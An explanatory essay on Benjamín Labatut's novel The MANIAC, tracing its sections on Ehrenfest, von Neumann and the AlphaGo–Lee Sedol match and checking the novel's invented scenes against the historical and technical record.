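# Benjamín Labatut's The MANIAC: from John von Neumann to AlphaGo

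## What is The MANIAC, and how is it put together?

*The MANIAC* is a work of fiction by the Chilean writer Benjamín Labatut, which Penguin Press published in October 2023. It is named after an early computer, and its main characters are real people. Paul Ehrenfest was an Austrian physicist who killed his son and himself in 1933. John von Neumann, who gets most of the 368 pages, was a Hungarian-American mathematician who worked on the atomic bomb and on the first modern computers. Lee Sedol is a South Korean master of Go, a board game in which two players place stones on a grid to surround territory. He lost a match to a computer program in 2016. Labatut joins their lives into a dark story about where artificial intelligence came from.

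Labatut, born in Rotterdam in 1980, spent part of his childhood in The Hague and lives in Santiago. Readers outside Chile know him for *When We Cease to Understand the World*, linked pieces about scientists such as Werner Heisenberg and Fritz Haber, which reached the shortlist of the International Booker Prize in 2021. He wrote that book in Spanish and *The MANIAC* in English. He went to a British school in the Netherlands, according to Publishers Weekly's *Benjamín Labatut at the Limit of Thought* (2023), and he told Dalva, in *Benjamín Labatut Will Not Be Profiled*, that he has been bilingual since he was about seven. Asked why he chose English, he deferred to Borges, who thought it the finer language. He was blunter with *The Globe and Mail*, saying that he does most of his reading in English and that the sounds of Spanish clash so much that plain prose in it is almost impossible.

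The idea for the book came from George Dyson's *Turing's Cathedral* (2012), a history of how a small group in Princeton built one of the first computers. Labatut also took other material from it. Its chapter titles include von Neumann's Hungarian name, the word MANIAC, the theory of self-reproducing automata (machines that build copies of themselves from a stored description) and the "universe" of Nils Barricelli, a little-known scientist who tried to evolve digital organisms, all of which return in the novel. Another chapter is called "V-40", and one of Labatut's witnesses compares a sinister hospital machine to a V-40 car engine. The novel's central irony had also already appeared in connection with Dyson's work. Introducing an interview with Dyson, The Technium's *Filling Turing's Cathedral* observes that the same group of young people invented the nuclear bomb and the computer at the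 same time. Labatut gives nearly the same thought to the physicist Richard Feynman.

The film director Bennett Miller made the cover image with DALL-E 2, OpenAI's picture generator, as the publisher explained in Literary Hub's *See the cover for Benjamín Labatut's new novel, The MANIAC* (2023). Miller asked for a vintage photograph of smoke pouring from a UFO that had crashed in the desert, then edited the results heavily, though most people will see a nuclear explosion in the final image.

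### Paul Ehrenfest

Labatut opens the book with an epigraph from Hadewijch of Brabant, a thirteenth-century mystic. A queen in a golden dress covered with eyes sets her foot on the speaker's throat and asks whether the speaker knows her. The speaker answers that she is the reason in the speaker's own soul. This conflict with reason continues in the titles of the book's parts, beginning with "PAUL or The Discovery of the Irrational".

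This short opening part begins on the morning of 25 September 1933, when Ehrenfest walks into an institute for disabled children in Amsterdam, shoots his fifteen-year-old son Vassily, who had Down syndrome, and then shoots himself. A third-person narrator goes back over the life that led to this act and returns to the same morning at the end. Within a few pages, the narrator also describes the suicide of the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann. In *Benjamin Labatut, The MANIAC*, the historian Steingart (2024) reads the two suicides as a sign of Labatut's main interest, mental breakdown.

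Ehrenfest taught at Leiden, where Fermi and Oppenheimer came to work with him, and Einstein called him the best teacher in the profession. Labatut makes him easy to love, a man who is happy only when giving himself to others. Labatut also develops the character of Ehrenfest's son Vassily, who has spent most of his years in care homes. In the book, Vassily sends his parents postcards of German scenery and clumsy letters, and Ehrenfest cries over them. The letters say that Vassily's best friend has been ill, and that he is in love with two girls in his class and also with the teacher.

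Ehrenfest then faces several crises at once. His marriage to the mathematician Tatyana Afanassjewa is failing, and he has a mistress. The new quantum mechanics gives correct answers that nobody can picture, and Ehrenfest, who wants to understand physics through intuition, sees his students turning into human calculators. Hitler takes power. Fearing the Nazi eugenics laws, Ehrenfest moves Vassily from Germany to the Netherlands, an episode that Protean's *The Dream of Reason Brings Forth Monsters* (2023) also highlights. The narrator draws on all this in the passage that reviewers quote most, where Ehrenfest senses a "strange new rationality" taking shape around him, a "profoundly inhuman form of intelligence" indifferent to people's needs. It is driven by logic and yet irrational, and it tempts clever people with promises of godlike control. On his last day Ehrenfest walks stiffly, like an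 automaton, and Dispatches' *Prisoners of Logic* suggests that he may have become the thing he was fighting.

The outline is true. Physics Today's *More is known about him than about her*, an article on Afanassjewa, places the deaths in the waiting room of Professor Waterink's institute in Amsterdam and gives the same order of events. *Paul Ehrenfest's final years* (Van Delft, 2014), a Physics Today article that draws on newly opened letters, describes a man with worsening depression and a private life in turmoil, who told his former student Samuel Goudsmit and others that he was planning to kill himself. Linda Hall Library's *Paul Ehrenfest* quotes an unsent 1932 letter to Einstein, Bohr and others in which Ehrenfest wrote that he had given up trying to follow the new physics. Labatut told Simon (2023), in *Benjamín Labatut's novel 'The Maniac' follows an AI scientist troubled by his work*,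 that there is a real letter in which Ehrenfest complains of a "mathematical plague" and of people like von Neumann, a complaint that links this part of the book to the next.

Labatut calls Ehrenfest a prophet, but the prophecy is harder to find in the historical record, and Labatut seems to have supplied much of it himself. Ehrenfest's unsent letter is about no longer being able to keep up, which is a more ordinary sorrow than foreseeing an inhuman intelligence. The phrase "strange new rationality" is the narrator's, although The Millions' *The Truthful Distortions of 'The MANIAC'* (2024) treats it as Ehrenfest's own.

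### The voices around von Neumann

Von Neumann was born in Budapest in 1903 to a prosperous Jewish family and died of cancer in 1957. As a young man he worked on the foundations of set theory and of quantum mechanics, and in 1933 he joined the first faculty of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. He co-founded game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what an opponent does. During the war he did calculations for the plutonium bomb, and afterwards he advised the American government on nuclear strategy. The basic layout of most computers, with a processor connected to a memory, is still named after him. In his last years he worked on self-reproducing automata and compared the computer with the brain.

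The part about him, "JOHN or The Mad Dreams of Reason", runs to 238 pages by Dalva's count. Labatut divides it into "The Limits of Logic", "The Delicate Balance of Terror" and "Ghosts in the Machine". It begins with a dozen pages of short italic pronouncements ("An alien among us"), which Dispatches compares to the voiceover of an action-film trailer. Then people who knew von Neumann take over, each speaking in the first person. These are the main ones:

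| Speaker | Relation to von Neumann | What Labatut uses the voice for |
|---|---|---|
| Eugene Wigner | Friend from school, later a Nobel laureate in physics | The longest testimony: the boy in Budapest, the change after Gödel, the deathbed |
| Margrit Kann and Nicholas von Neumann | Mother and brother | Childhood; Nicholas recalls a night spent with an automatic loom that read punched cards |
| Mariette Kövesi | First wife | Boyhood war games, and whether simulated wars feed the appetite for real ones |
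| George Pólya, Gábor Szegő and Theodore von Kármán | Older Hungarian scientists, teachers among them | The student years and the first moral alarm |
| Richard Feynman | Physicist at Los Alamos | The atomic bomb, told with jokes and a good deal of Go |
| Oskar Morgenstern | Economist, co-founder of game theory | Mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that two nuclear powers are deterred because each could destroy the other even after an attack; also doubts about it |
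| Julian Bigelow | Engineer | The building of the computer |
| Sydney Brenner | Biologist | Self-reproducing machines and their bearing on biology |
| Nils Barricelli | Scientist who ran digital organisms on the computer | Artificial life, and a grudge against von Neumann |
| Klára Dán | Second wife, programmer | The marriage, and the great men seen at home |
| Marina von Neumann | Daughter | The last months |

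The voices are uneven. Dispatches finds Feynman, Szegő and above all Klára thrilling, but complains that Wigner often sounds just like Labatut. The Millions finds traces of H. P. Lovecraft in von Kármán's voice and of Edgar Allan Poe in Barricelli's. Turn and Work's *Benjamin Labatut interviewed in The Guardian* quotes an interview in which Labatut protested that capturing voices is of no importance to him.

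Von Neumann never narrates a chapter. Labatut told Dalva that a single narrator has too much authority and that monsters and gods should not have a voice. Labatut nodded when Publishers Weekly asked whether von Neumann works like the shark in *Jaws*.

The last part, "LEE or The Delusions of Artificial Intelligence", returns to a third-person narrator and covers the March 2016 match in which DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one. It is much closer to reporting and quotes from a documentary about the match, as *The Quantum Chaos of Literature* (The New York Review of Books, 2025) notes with some disappointment.

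### Which computer is the MANIAC?

Two computers were called MANIAC, short for Mathematical Analyzer, Numerical Integrator and Computer, and the reviews tend to identify the wrong one. The New York Review of Books and Publishers Weekly both place the title's computer at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico, and Publishers Weekly adds that the title also refers to von Neumann. Dyson's MANIAC, however, was at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton.

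The Princeton machine came first, and work on it began in 1946, according to *1953*, a short history of early computer experiments in physics (Lepri, Livi and Ruffo, 2023). Sullivan (2012), reviewing *Turing's Cathedral*, explains that Bigelow did the essential engineering and that the machine's main purpose was to model thermonuclear weapons. Klára wrote much of the code for the early weapons work. Poundstone's *Review of George Dyson's "Turing's Cathedral"* dates the finished machine to about 1951. When it was free, it also ran Barricelli's calculations on evolution.

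Von Neumann avoided patents and published detailed progress reports so that other groups could build the machine. At Los Alamos, Nicholas Metropolis directed the construction of a copy, which first ran in March 1952. He chose the name MANIAC in the hope of putting a stop to silly acronyms. The copy's first task was a more precise and extensive calculation of the thermonuclear process. Lepri and colleagues give the memory as five kilobytes, less than a single phone icon takes up, and this figure can serve for both machines. In 1956 the Los Alamos computer became the first to beat a person at a kind of chess, played on a six-by-six board without bishops.

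Labatut's MANIAC is essentially the Princeton machine. In the novel, von Neumann builds it at the Institute after the war, and Bigelow tells the story. But Feynman also plays chess against the MANIAC and wins, as The Millions mentions, and the chess program belonged to the Los Alamos machine. Labatut seems to use one name for both machines when it suits him.

### A novel or not

The speakers in the von Neumann part have no interviewer and no stated occasion for speaking, so critics have had to guess at the form. Dalva calls it a faux oral history. *True Enough*, in the Cleveland Review of Books, compares the speakers to witnesses at a trial, and The Stinging Fly likens the chapters to diary entries. Labatut himself compares the speakers to ghosts talking around a grave.

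Labatut calls the book "a work of fiction based on fact". He told *The Telegraph* in 2023 that all the science is true, and added that everything a writer writes is fiction anyway. The theorems, the machines and most of the events come from sources, while the thoughts and nearly all the speech come from Labatut. He told Nowakowski, in *Benjamín Labatut*, that the best things in his books come from academic papers that nobody reads or cites, and Steingart, who has plenty of objections, grants that the narrative rests on careful work. Von Neumann's daughter, who read the book at 88, was surprised that Labatut knew about a piece of graph paper she had carried in her pocket as a girl, a detail that is not in her memoir. She also told Dalva that she would never have used the word "hubby", which Labatut has her say.

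Labatut told Publishers Weekly that he would outlaw novels if he were a dictator, and that he would be ashamed when people called this book one. Issues in Science and Technology's *Like the Web Is Part of the Spider* agrees that it isn't strictly a novel. The Millions calls it a novel, and 4Columns' *The MANIAC* calls it fan fiction, without meaning that as an insult. Cleveland Review of Books prefers "nonfiction novel", meaning fiction that draws so heavily on real people and events that a reader can't tell where the invention begins. That is probably the most useful term, because it describes a difficulty readers actually have. The critic for The New York Review of Books knew that Wigner's real memoir had none of the book's poetry, and found it distracting to keep sorting out who had said what.

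At least one reviewer mistook Labatut's words for von Neumann's. Issues in Science and Technology took its headline from a line about technology being part of us as the web is part of the spider, and credited the line to an essay that von Neumann published in 1955. As The Millions points out, von Neumann never wrote those words. They come from a last letter to Wigner in the book, in which Labatut loosely paraphrases the essay.

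## How does the book lead from a crisis in mathematics to thinking machines, and how much of it happened?

The part of *The MANIAC* about von Neumann presents his life as a chain of causes. Mathematics turns out to be unable to prove its own consistency, so the brilliant young von Neumann loses his faith in it and turns his talent to bombs, then to computers, then to machines that might live and think without us. Labatut has Eugene Wigner, von Neumann's friend from school, describe the turning point. "From Gödel onward," Wigner says in a passage quoted in Falltide's *Beyond the Limits of Human Reason*, "I was always afraid of him". Wigner thinks that losing his "juvenile faith in mathematics" made von Neumann free, and therefore dangerous. Most of the events in this chain happened, but there is much less evidence that each led to the next.

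### Gödel and the lost faith

By the early twentieth century, Georg Cantor's theory of infinite sets had run into contradictions. The best known concerns the set of all sets that don't contain themselves: if it contains itself then it doesn't, and if it doesn't then it does. The Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer wanted to give up the methods that allowed such contradictions. In *The Mathematician* (1947), von Neumann estimated that this would have affected a good half of modern mathematics, including parts nobody had doubted. David Hilbert, in Göttingen, hoped to save all of it. Hilbert's programme was to base mathematics on a fixed set of axioms and then prove, by reasoning simple enough for even Brouwer to accept, that the axioms never lead to a contradiction.

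Von Neumann worked on this proof, and on 5 September 1930 he presented the programme at a conference in Königsberg. Two days later, in the closing discussion, the 24-year-old Kurt Gödel announced a result that ruined the programme. According to *Almost von Neumann, Definitely Gödel* (Formica, 2011), von Neumann was the only mathematician there who took notice, and he drew Gödel aside to talk.

Gödel proved in his first incompleteness theorem that any consistent system of axioms rich enough for a certain amount of arithmetic has statements that nobody can prove or disprove from the axioms. He coded formulas and proofs as numbers, so that a statement about proofs became a statement about numbers. He could then construct a sentence, A, which amounts to "A has no proof in this system". If the system is consistent, A has no proof, and so A is true.

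The second theorem is that no such system can prove its own consistency. Let W be the formula for "this system is consistent". The argument that A has no proof assumes only that the system is consistent, and mathematicians can carry out that argument inside the system, which proves "if W, then A". A proof of W would therefore give a proof of A, but A has no proof.

Von Neumann found this second theorem independently. He wrote to Gödel about it on 20 November 1930, hoping to publish soon, and Gödel answered that he had known it for about three months. On 29 November von Neumann gave up any claim to it. His proof, which differed from Gödel's, is lost.

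Von Plato's *Can Mathematics Be Proved Consistent?* uses Gödel's shorthand notebooks to reconstruct how the second theorem got into Gödel's paper. Gödel had already stated the theorem in a short notice that appeared in October, but the paper the journal received on 17 November didn't include it. He wrote the missing section over the weekend after von Neumann's letter came, and his editor sent it to the printer on the Monday. Von Plato calls this a trick to keep von Neumann from publishing. Gödel promised a full proof in a second part, which never appeared.

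Gödel's results clearly shook von Neumann. He was lecturing on Hilbert's ideas in Berlin that autumn, and the philosopher Carl Hempel, who attended, remembered him dropping the subject and spending the rest of the course on Gödel's results. Von Neumann told Gödel that there was now "no rigorous justification for classical mathematics", a gloomier conclusion than Gödel drew at first. In 1947 he admitted how "humiliatingly easily" his views on absolute mathematical truth had changed, three times in a row. But he also said that mathematicians had carried on with classical mathematics because it was elegant and useful, and he thought its foundation at least as sound as the existence of the electron.

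Von Neumann, the man Wigner fears in the novel, also carried on doing pure mathematics for much of the decade after Gödel. In 1931 he proved the mean ergodic theorem, a result about the long-run averages of moving systems. In the second half of the decade he created the theory of operator algebras, which studies whole families of transformations of infinite-dimensional spaces. His papers on it fill the third volume of his collected works, according to *Three Questions About John von Neumann* (Nathanson, 2023). He also invented continuous geometry, which has no points and in which the dimension of a space can be any number from 0 to 1. He was still proud of his pure mathematics years later. The biographical article *John von Neumann* quotes a short list of facts he gave the National Academy of Sciences, in which he named his work on quantum mechanics, operator theory and the ergodic theorem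 as his most essential and left out his work on the bomb, the computer and game theory.

Von Neumann's idea of where mathematics gets its strength did change. Rédei, in *Parallels and Divergencies*, argues that Gödel's result led him to see rigour as something that shifts over time, and to look for the source of good mathematics in the natural sciences. Gödel was only part of the cause, since von Neumann had already turned to the mathematics of quantum physics in Göttingen in 1926 and 1927. He also held no grudge against Gödel. In 1939, when Gödel was trying to leave Austria, von Neumann wrote that he was "absolutely irreplaceable" and pressed the Institute for Advanced Study to get him a visa.

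Gödel's theorems are about what follows from a particular set of axioms, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains. A statement that one system leaves open may be provable in another, and mathematicians can often prove a system consistent by going outside it. Some readers take from the novel a much bigger catastrophe than the one Gödel caused. *Nightmares of Reason*, by the critic Ed Simon (2023), goes beyond anything Gödel proved when it concludes that if nothing is real then everything is permitted, and it has von Neumann going off to the Pentagon for that reason.

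### The bomb and the balance of terror

As a visiting consultant at Los Alamos, von Neumann helped design the explosive lenses, shaped charges that squeeze a ball of plutonium evenly from every side. After the war he pushed for the hydrogen bomb, although the Atomic Energy Commission's advisers had warned in October 1949 that using it would involve "a decision to slaughter a vast number of civilians". He also wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could hit back. In 1950, by one report, he answered anyone who proposed bombing the Soviets tomorrow with "why not today?" Nathanson traces the remark to Clay Blair's obituary in *Life*, *Passing of a Great Mind* (1957), so it was printed only after von Neumann's death, but it fits what else historians know of his views. He dropped the idea of attacking first once the Soviets had enough weapons to retaliate.

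In the novel, game theory belongs to this cold period after the loss of faith. In fact von Neumann published its central theorem in 1928, two years before Königsberg. The theorem covers games between two players in which one wins exactly what the other loses. Suppose each player chooses among moves at random, with odds p for the first player and q for the second, and A is the table of the first player's winnings. Then

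max over p of min over q of pᵀAq = min over q of max over p of pᵀAq.

The left side is the most the first player can be sure of winning on average, and the right side is the lowest average to which the second player can limit those winnings. Because the two are equal, each player has a best strategy, which guarantees that average whatever the other does. If two children each show a coin and one of them wins whenever the coins match, each child's best strategy is to show heads half the time, at random.

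Both sides can lose everything in a nuclear standoff, so it isn't a game of this sort. Mutual assured destruction (MAD) therefore doesn't follow from the theorem, and the strategists who developed deterrence had to add a good deal to it. Labatut's Morgenstern is uneasy about this. In a passage quoted by The Millions, he asks whether there is really "a rational course of action in every situation".

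Nathanson writes that von Neumann later promoted MAD forcefully, though he offers no quotation to show this, as he does for the first strike. Von Neumann certainly argued for long-range missiles with small, powerful warheads, which deterrence came to depend on. Historians usually credit the name to Donald Brennan, a strategist at the Hudson Institute who opposed the doctrine and chose the acronym to mock it, some years after von Neumann's death. Labatut's heading for these chapters, "The Delicate Balance of Terror", is the title of an essay, also published after von Neumann's death, by the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, who thought the balance much less stable than people assumed.

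One of the most chilling lines in this part is probably authentic. Labatut has von Neumann say that it would be unethical for scientists "not to do what they know is feasible", however terrible the consequences. The New York Review of Books treats the line as Labatut's own, but George Dyson found nearly the same words in the unpublished memoir of Klára, von Neumann's second wife. Reviewers have also made the opposite mistake, attributing Labatut's line about the spider's web to von Neumann.

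Nathanson gives more ordinary reasons than Gödel's work for von Neumann's turn to the military. Von Neumann grew up rich, wanted to be rich again, and enjoyed the company of admirals and cabinet secretaries. He was also good at applied problems, and there were plenty of them during the war. Many of his colleagues at the Institute disliked both the computer and the weapons work, and by the mid-1950s he was planning to leave for California.

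### Machines that make machines

The weapons work also changed what people asked of computers. Stanisław Ulam, von Neumann's closest friend in America, thought of answering questions too hard to calculate exactly by running many random trials and counting the results. This is the Monte Carlo method, which Labatut's Feynman calls "weaponized randomness". For example, to find out how neutrons spread through a bomb, the programmer follows thousands of imaginary neutrons, deciding each collision by chance. Falltide sees the method as the bridge to modern AI, in which a network of artificial neurons learns from huge numbers of examples and trials without anyone writing out the rules. The comparison is loose, but it explains why Labatut spends time on the method, since it lets a machine reach a result without reasoning step by step.

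Von Neumann then asked whether a machine could build another machine as complicated as itself. There is an obvious difficulty. To copy itself, the machine seems to need a complete plan of itself, and a complete plan would have to include the plan, and so on without end. His solution, which he presented in 1948, was a self-reproducing automaton with a constructor, a copier, a controller and a stored description of those three parts. It works like this:

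1. The controller starts the constructor, which reads the description as instructions and builds a new constructor, copier and controller.
2. The controller starts the copier, which duplicates the description symbol by symbol without interpreting it.
3. The controller puts the duplicate into the new machine and sets it going.

The description never has to describe itself, because the automaton uses it twice, once as instructions to follow and once as text to copy. If a random error slips into the text, the offspring may inherit it, so such machines could in principle evolve. Living cells work in much the same way, reading their DNA to make proteins and copying it when they divide. Von Neumann made his argument before Watson and Crick published DNA's structure in 1953. The parallel with cells is why Labatut brings in the biologist Sydney Brenner, who also admired the argument in real life.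 Von Neumann later developed a version on an endless grid of squares, each in one of 29 states. He left it unfinished, and his colleague Arthur Burks completed it for publication in 1966.

In 1953 Nils Barricelli tried something different and ran it on the Institute's computer. He created a small universe, a ring of 512 cells that he filled with numbers by shuffling playing cards. At each step a number copied itself into another cell, at a distance that depended on its own value and on its neighbours. When different numbers landed in the same cell, another rule determined whether it stayed empty or took a new number, which counted as a mutation. Over thousands of generations he saw groups of numbers that could reproduce only together, and parasites that lived off them. Quite often one dull pattern took over and nothing more happened.

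Barricelli doubted that mutation and selection were enough to explain evolution, and thought that simple things first had to combine. Von Neumann also seems to have had doubts about blind chance. *John von Neumann's 1950s Change to Philosopher of Computation* (Meyer, 2020) retells Heisenberg's story of von Neumann leading a biologist to the window, pointing to a white villa on a hill and explaining, deadpan, that it arose by accident over millions of years.

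In the novel the two men fall out, von Neumann takes away Barricelli's access to the machine, and Barricelli is left bitter. But Barricelli returned to the Institute in 1954 and again in 1956, which is hard to reconcile with a banishment. There may have been some coolness between them, but Labatut seems to have invented the banishment. He probably also invented the motive he gives von Neumann. Labatut's Klára speaks of a marriage "barren in almost all respects", and The New York Review of Books reads the artificial creatures as a substitute for the children the couple never had, though von Neumann did have a daughter, Marina, from his first marriage.

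### The hospital

In August 1955 doctors found that von Neumann had cancer that had spread. He entered Walter Reed, the Army hospital in Washington, in March 1956 and died there on 8 February 1957. The military guarded him day and night in case he gave away secrets. He asked for a priest, and a Benedictine, Anselm Strittmatter, attended him. Von Neumann had become a Catholic in 1930 but hadn't practised much, and he told Marina that it was a difficult religion to live in but the best one to die in.

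Labatut adds two scenes. In the first, Wigner finds von Neumann drunk, shirtless and sobbing as he struggles to put on tefillin, the leather straps that observant Jews wear for prayer. In the second, the military attaché Vincent Ford hears machines start behind the door, then screams. The next morning he sees a blackened hand slip from the trolley, covered in small white spots as if from electrodes. Nathanson, who used the Institute's archives, mentions nothing like this, and it appears to be entirely invented. The New York Review of Books describes the real guard and the burning machine in the same paragraph, so a reader could easily take both as biography.

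Von Neumann did go on working. The biographical memoir on the website of the National Academy of Sciences (2024) mentions plans for a treatise on the logic of games, of instructions for computers, and of networks "both electrical and nervous". He was also preparing lectures for Yale, which were published after his death as *The Computer and the Brain* (1958). Comparing computers with brains, he observed that nerve cells are slow and imprecise but work in enormous numbers at once. He suspected that written mathematics is only a secondary language, built on a different one that the nervous system uses. He also said that a network of artificial neurons could do anything that someone could describe in words, but that for something really complicated, the network might be simpler than any description of it.

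In the novel, somebody asks the dying von Neumann what a machine would need to resemble a human mind. He answers that it would have to grow, learn to use language freely, and play "like a child". The answer is lovely and prepares the reader for the Go match, but Labatut seems to have invented it.

Von Neumann's most famous remark about the future comes from his friend Ulam, who recalled in *John von Neumann* (1958) a conversation about technology speeding up until it seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life as we know it couldn't go on. Ed Simon reads this as a prophecy of machines that surpass us, which is what many people now mean by "singularity", but Ulam's sentence is about technological change and ways of life in general and doesn't mention machine minds.

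A letter from March 1956, *Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann* (Gödel, 1956), provides a better link between Gödel and thinking machines. Gödel wrote it the day after von Neumann told Robert Oppenheimer, the Institute's director, that he meant to resign. He wished von Neumann well and asked how quickly φ(n) grows, where φ(n) is the number of steps the best possible machine needs, in the worst case, to decide whether a formula has a proof n symbols long. Gödel knew that φ(n) must grow at least in proportion to n. If it grew no faster than n or n², he wrote, machines could entirely replace mathematicians on yes-or-no questions, "apart from formulating the axioms". He thought such slow growth quite possible. Nobody has found a reply, but computer scientists now regard the letter as an early statement of their best-known problem, P versus NP. Gödel's theorems had supposedly ended the dream of mechanical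 mathematics, yet 25 years later he was asking how much of it a machine might do.

### Reason, madness and the dead

Ed Simon admires the book as a condemnation of the "cult of rationality". He argues that reason pushed far enough becomes its opposite, and that the best example is MAD, a plan for universal death that its supporters took for clear thinking. He thinks our trouble comes from too much reason. Von Neumann's case for a first strike does fit this reading. If war was certain and the enemy grew stronger every month, it made sense to attack at once. But the premise that war was certain was weak, since the war he predicted never came. He needed to doubt his assumptions more, and such doubt is also part of reasoning.

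The historian Steingart likes Labatut's explanations of the mathematics but objects to how he portrays science. She complains that the other characters are sidekicks who serve to show how brilliant von Neumann was. Protean disagrees, saying that so many voices reflect how collaborative modern science is. Steingart seems closer to the truth. Nearly all the speakers talk about von Neumann, whereas the real history is full of shared work: the second theorem grew out of a conversation with Gödel, Ulam had the idea for Monte Carlo, and Burks finished the automaton.

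She also objects to the sharp line between reason and belief. The novel's Wigner is appalled that a man as rational as von Neumann should turn to religion, but historians have long argued that the two mix. Von Neumann's case supports her. He is said to have argued that believing at the end was the more logical choice as long as eternal damnation was possible, a gambler's calculation that was very much in character.

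Steingart's last complaint is about the cliché of the mad mathematician. Cantor, Gödel and John Nash are famous partly because they fell ill, and she says that mathematicians are no more prone to mental illness than plumbers or teachers. She gives no figures, but she is surely right that the cliché flatters the profession and that mathematicians have helped to keep it alive. Von Neumann doesn't fit it well anyway, because he was sociable and worldly, and cancer caused his collapse.

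The critic in The New York Review of Books worries instead about the artistic responsibility of putting testimony into the mouths of dead people. The Millions answers by citing W. G. Sebald, who said that writers adulterate the truth in the hope of reaching a higher one, and Labatut's own statement that a novelist must be willing to "pervert and distort" the raw material. A blog post, *When we cease to tell the truth* (2025), examines one such distortion, in a scene where Klára describes von Neumann's appearance on a television programme for young people. She says the boy who interviews him is a head taller than he is, but in the surviving film they are about the same height. The blogger doesn't mind, because the exaggeration shows how bitter Klára is as she watches her husband explain radiation counters when she believes radiation has already killed him.

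That defence seems fair for a few inches, but it is harder to extend to the electrodes. The scene may express something true about how the military valued von Neumann's brain. But Vincent Ford was a real officer, and a reader who doesn't know the biography can't tell that the machine is fictional while the guard at the door is not.

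## What does the AlphaGo ending show, and does it still hold?

In the novel, the dying von Neumann says that a machine with something like a human mind would have to play like a child. The book's last part, about 80 pages long, is about a machine that plays Go. It describes how the London company DeepMind built AlphaGo, the program's match with Lee Sedol, and Lee's later retirement from professional Go. The facts are easier to check here than anywhere else in the book, because DeepMind published its method and, by its own count, more than 200 million people watched the match.

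IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, mainly by searching through enormous numbers of positions. Go has far too many possible games for that approach. A player has about 250 legal moves each turn, compared with about 35 in chess, and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with about 80, so Go has roughly 250¹⁵⁰, or 10³⁶⁰, possible games.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

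DeepMind described the program in *Nature* six weeks before the match. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) explains how two kinds of neural network make the search tree smaller. A policy network suggests which moves are worth considering, so the program can ignore the rest. A value network estimates who will win from a given position, so the program needn't play every line to the end.

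They built these in stages:

1. They trained a policy network on 30 million positions from games between people on an online server, adjusting it to predict the move the human had played. On positions it hadn't seen, it was right 57.0% of the time. The best earlier program managed 44.4%.
2. They made a copy of this network and had it play against earlier versions of itself. After each game they adjusted it to make the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. The copy beat the original in more than 80% of games. Without looking ahead at all, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program that ran 100,000 simulations per move.
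3. They trained the value network on 30 million positions, each from a different game that the improved copy had played against itself. Complete human games had worked badly, because neighbouring positions differ by a single stone but share a result, and the network simply memorised the results.

AlphaGo combines the networks in a tree search. It runs many simulations from the current position, and at each step of a simulation it picks the move with the highest value of

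Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N).

Q is the average result of earlier simulations of the move, P is the probability the policy network gives it, and N is how often the simulations have already tried it. The search therefore starts with moves a strong human would consider. As it repeats a move, the bonus u shrinks and Q matters more. When a simulation reaches a new position, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of a quick game that a smaller, cruder network plays to the end. After all the simulations, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

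The team used the network that imitates people for P, although the self-taught copy played better. The imitator worked better in the search, presumably because people consider a wider variety of promising moves. Its suggestions came from human games, so the program was less alien than it looks in the novel. The program won 494 of 495 games against other programs, and in October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. Lee faced a later version with a similar design.

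In *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, Dean (2026), who teaches the method at Cornell, points out that AlphaGo was built from fairly standard pieces on a very large scale. She broadly agrees with a DeepMind engineer who calls it "really a very, very simple program" in the documentary about the match.

### Five games in Seoul

All five games ended in resignation, as *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* records.

| Game | Date (2016) | AlphaGo's colour | Winner | What happened |
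|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 March | White | AlphaGo | Lee tried an unusual opening, and AlphaGo later invaded his territory |
| 2 | 10 March | Black | AlphaGo | AlphaGo played move 37 |
| 3 | 12 March | White | AlphaGo | Lee attacked early and lost, which decided the match |
| 4 | 13 March | Black | Lee | Lee played move 78 |
| 5 | 15 March | White | AlphaGo | AlphaGo made an early mistake but recovered |

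Move 37 was a shoulder hit on the fifth line, a stone placed diagonally above one of Lee's. Players had long thought this was too high, because it lets the opponent take solid territory underneath. Lee had gone out to smoke when AlphaGo played it, and after coming back he took more than 12 minutes to answer. Commentators first thought it was a mistake. According to Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, the stone was in exactly the right place about a hundred moves later. Lee said he had thought AlphaGo was a machine that calculated probabilities, but this move changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

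The day after losing the match, Lee played move 78 in the middle of the board, a wedge between black stones. AlphaGo had been ahead, but its next moves were poor. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, wrote that the mistake came at move 79, when the value network still gave AlphaGo about a 70% chance of winning, an estimate that collapsed only around move 87. Commentators called Lee's wedge divine. But Aja Huang, who placed the stones for AlphaGo, later said the team had fixed the weakness and the corrected program kept its lead after the same move. Lee's move was brilliant because it was so hard to answer during the game, even though a good enough answer existed.

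The figure of one in ten thousand given for both moves is the estimated chance that a human would play the move. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* gives it this meaning for both moves, and Dean traces the estimate for move 37 to the network trained on human games. Reviewers have misunderstood the figure, and the New York Review of Books describes it as the chance of winning. It couldn't have been that, because AlphaGo would hardly choose a move with such a low estimated chance of winning. katbailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, reasons that the simulations must have produced very good results for move 37 to outweigh the low probability that a human would play it.

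AlphaGo estimated that a human was unlikely to play move 37, which counted against the move, but chose it after searching ahead. Its estimate for Lee's move 78 was also low, so its search probably spent little time on that reply. These estimates are rough, since the published version of the network guessed wrong about four times in ten, and Lee did play move 78.

### The film and the boy who played chess

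The chapter's main source is *AlphaGo* (2017), a documentary by Greg Kohs. The blogger according2plan, in *Flattened by Genius*, loved the novel, then watched the film and was disappointed to find that Labatut had retold it almost word for word, down to the cigarette breaks. The complaint is probably a bit unfair, since both works follow the same five games, but Labatut's reliance on the film does explain why this part is so much less inventive than the rest of the book. Some of the chapter's best explanations also come from the film. In a passage the blogger quotes, the DeepMind researcher Thore Graepel says that AlphaGo would choose a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by 20, so a move that looks timid to a human player can be the one most likely to win the game.

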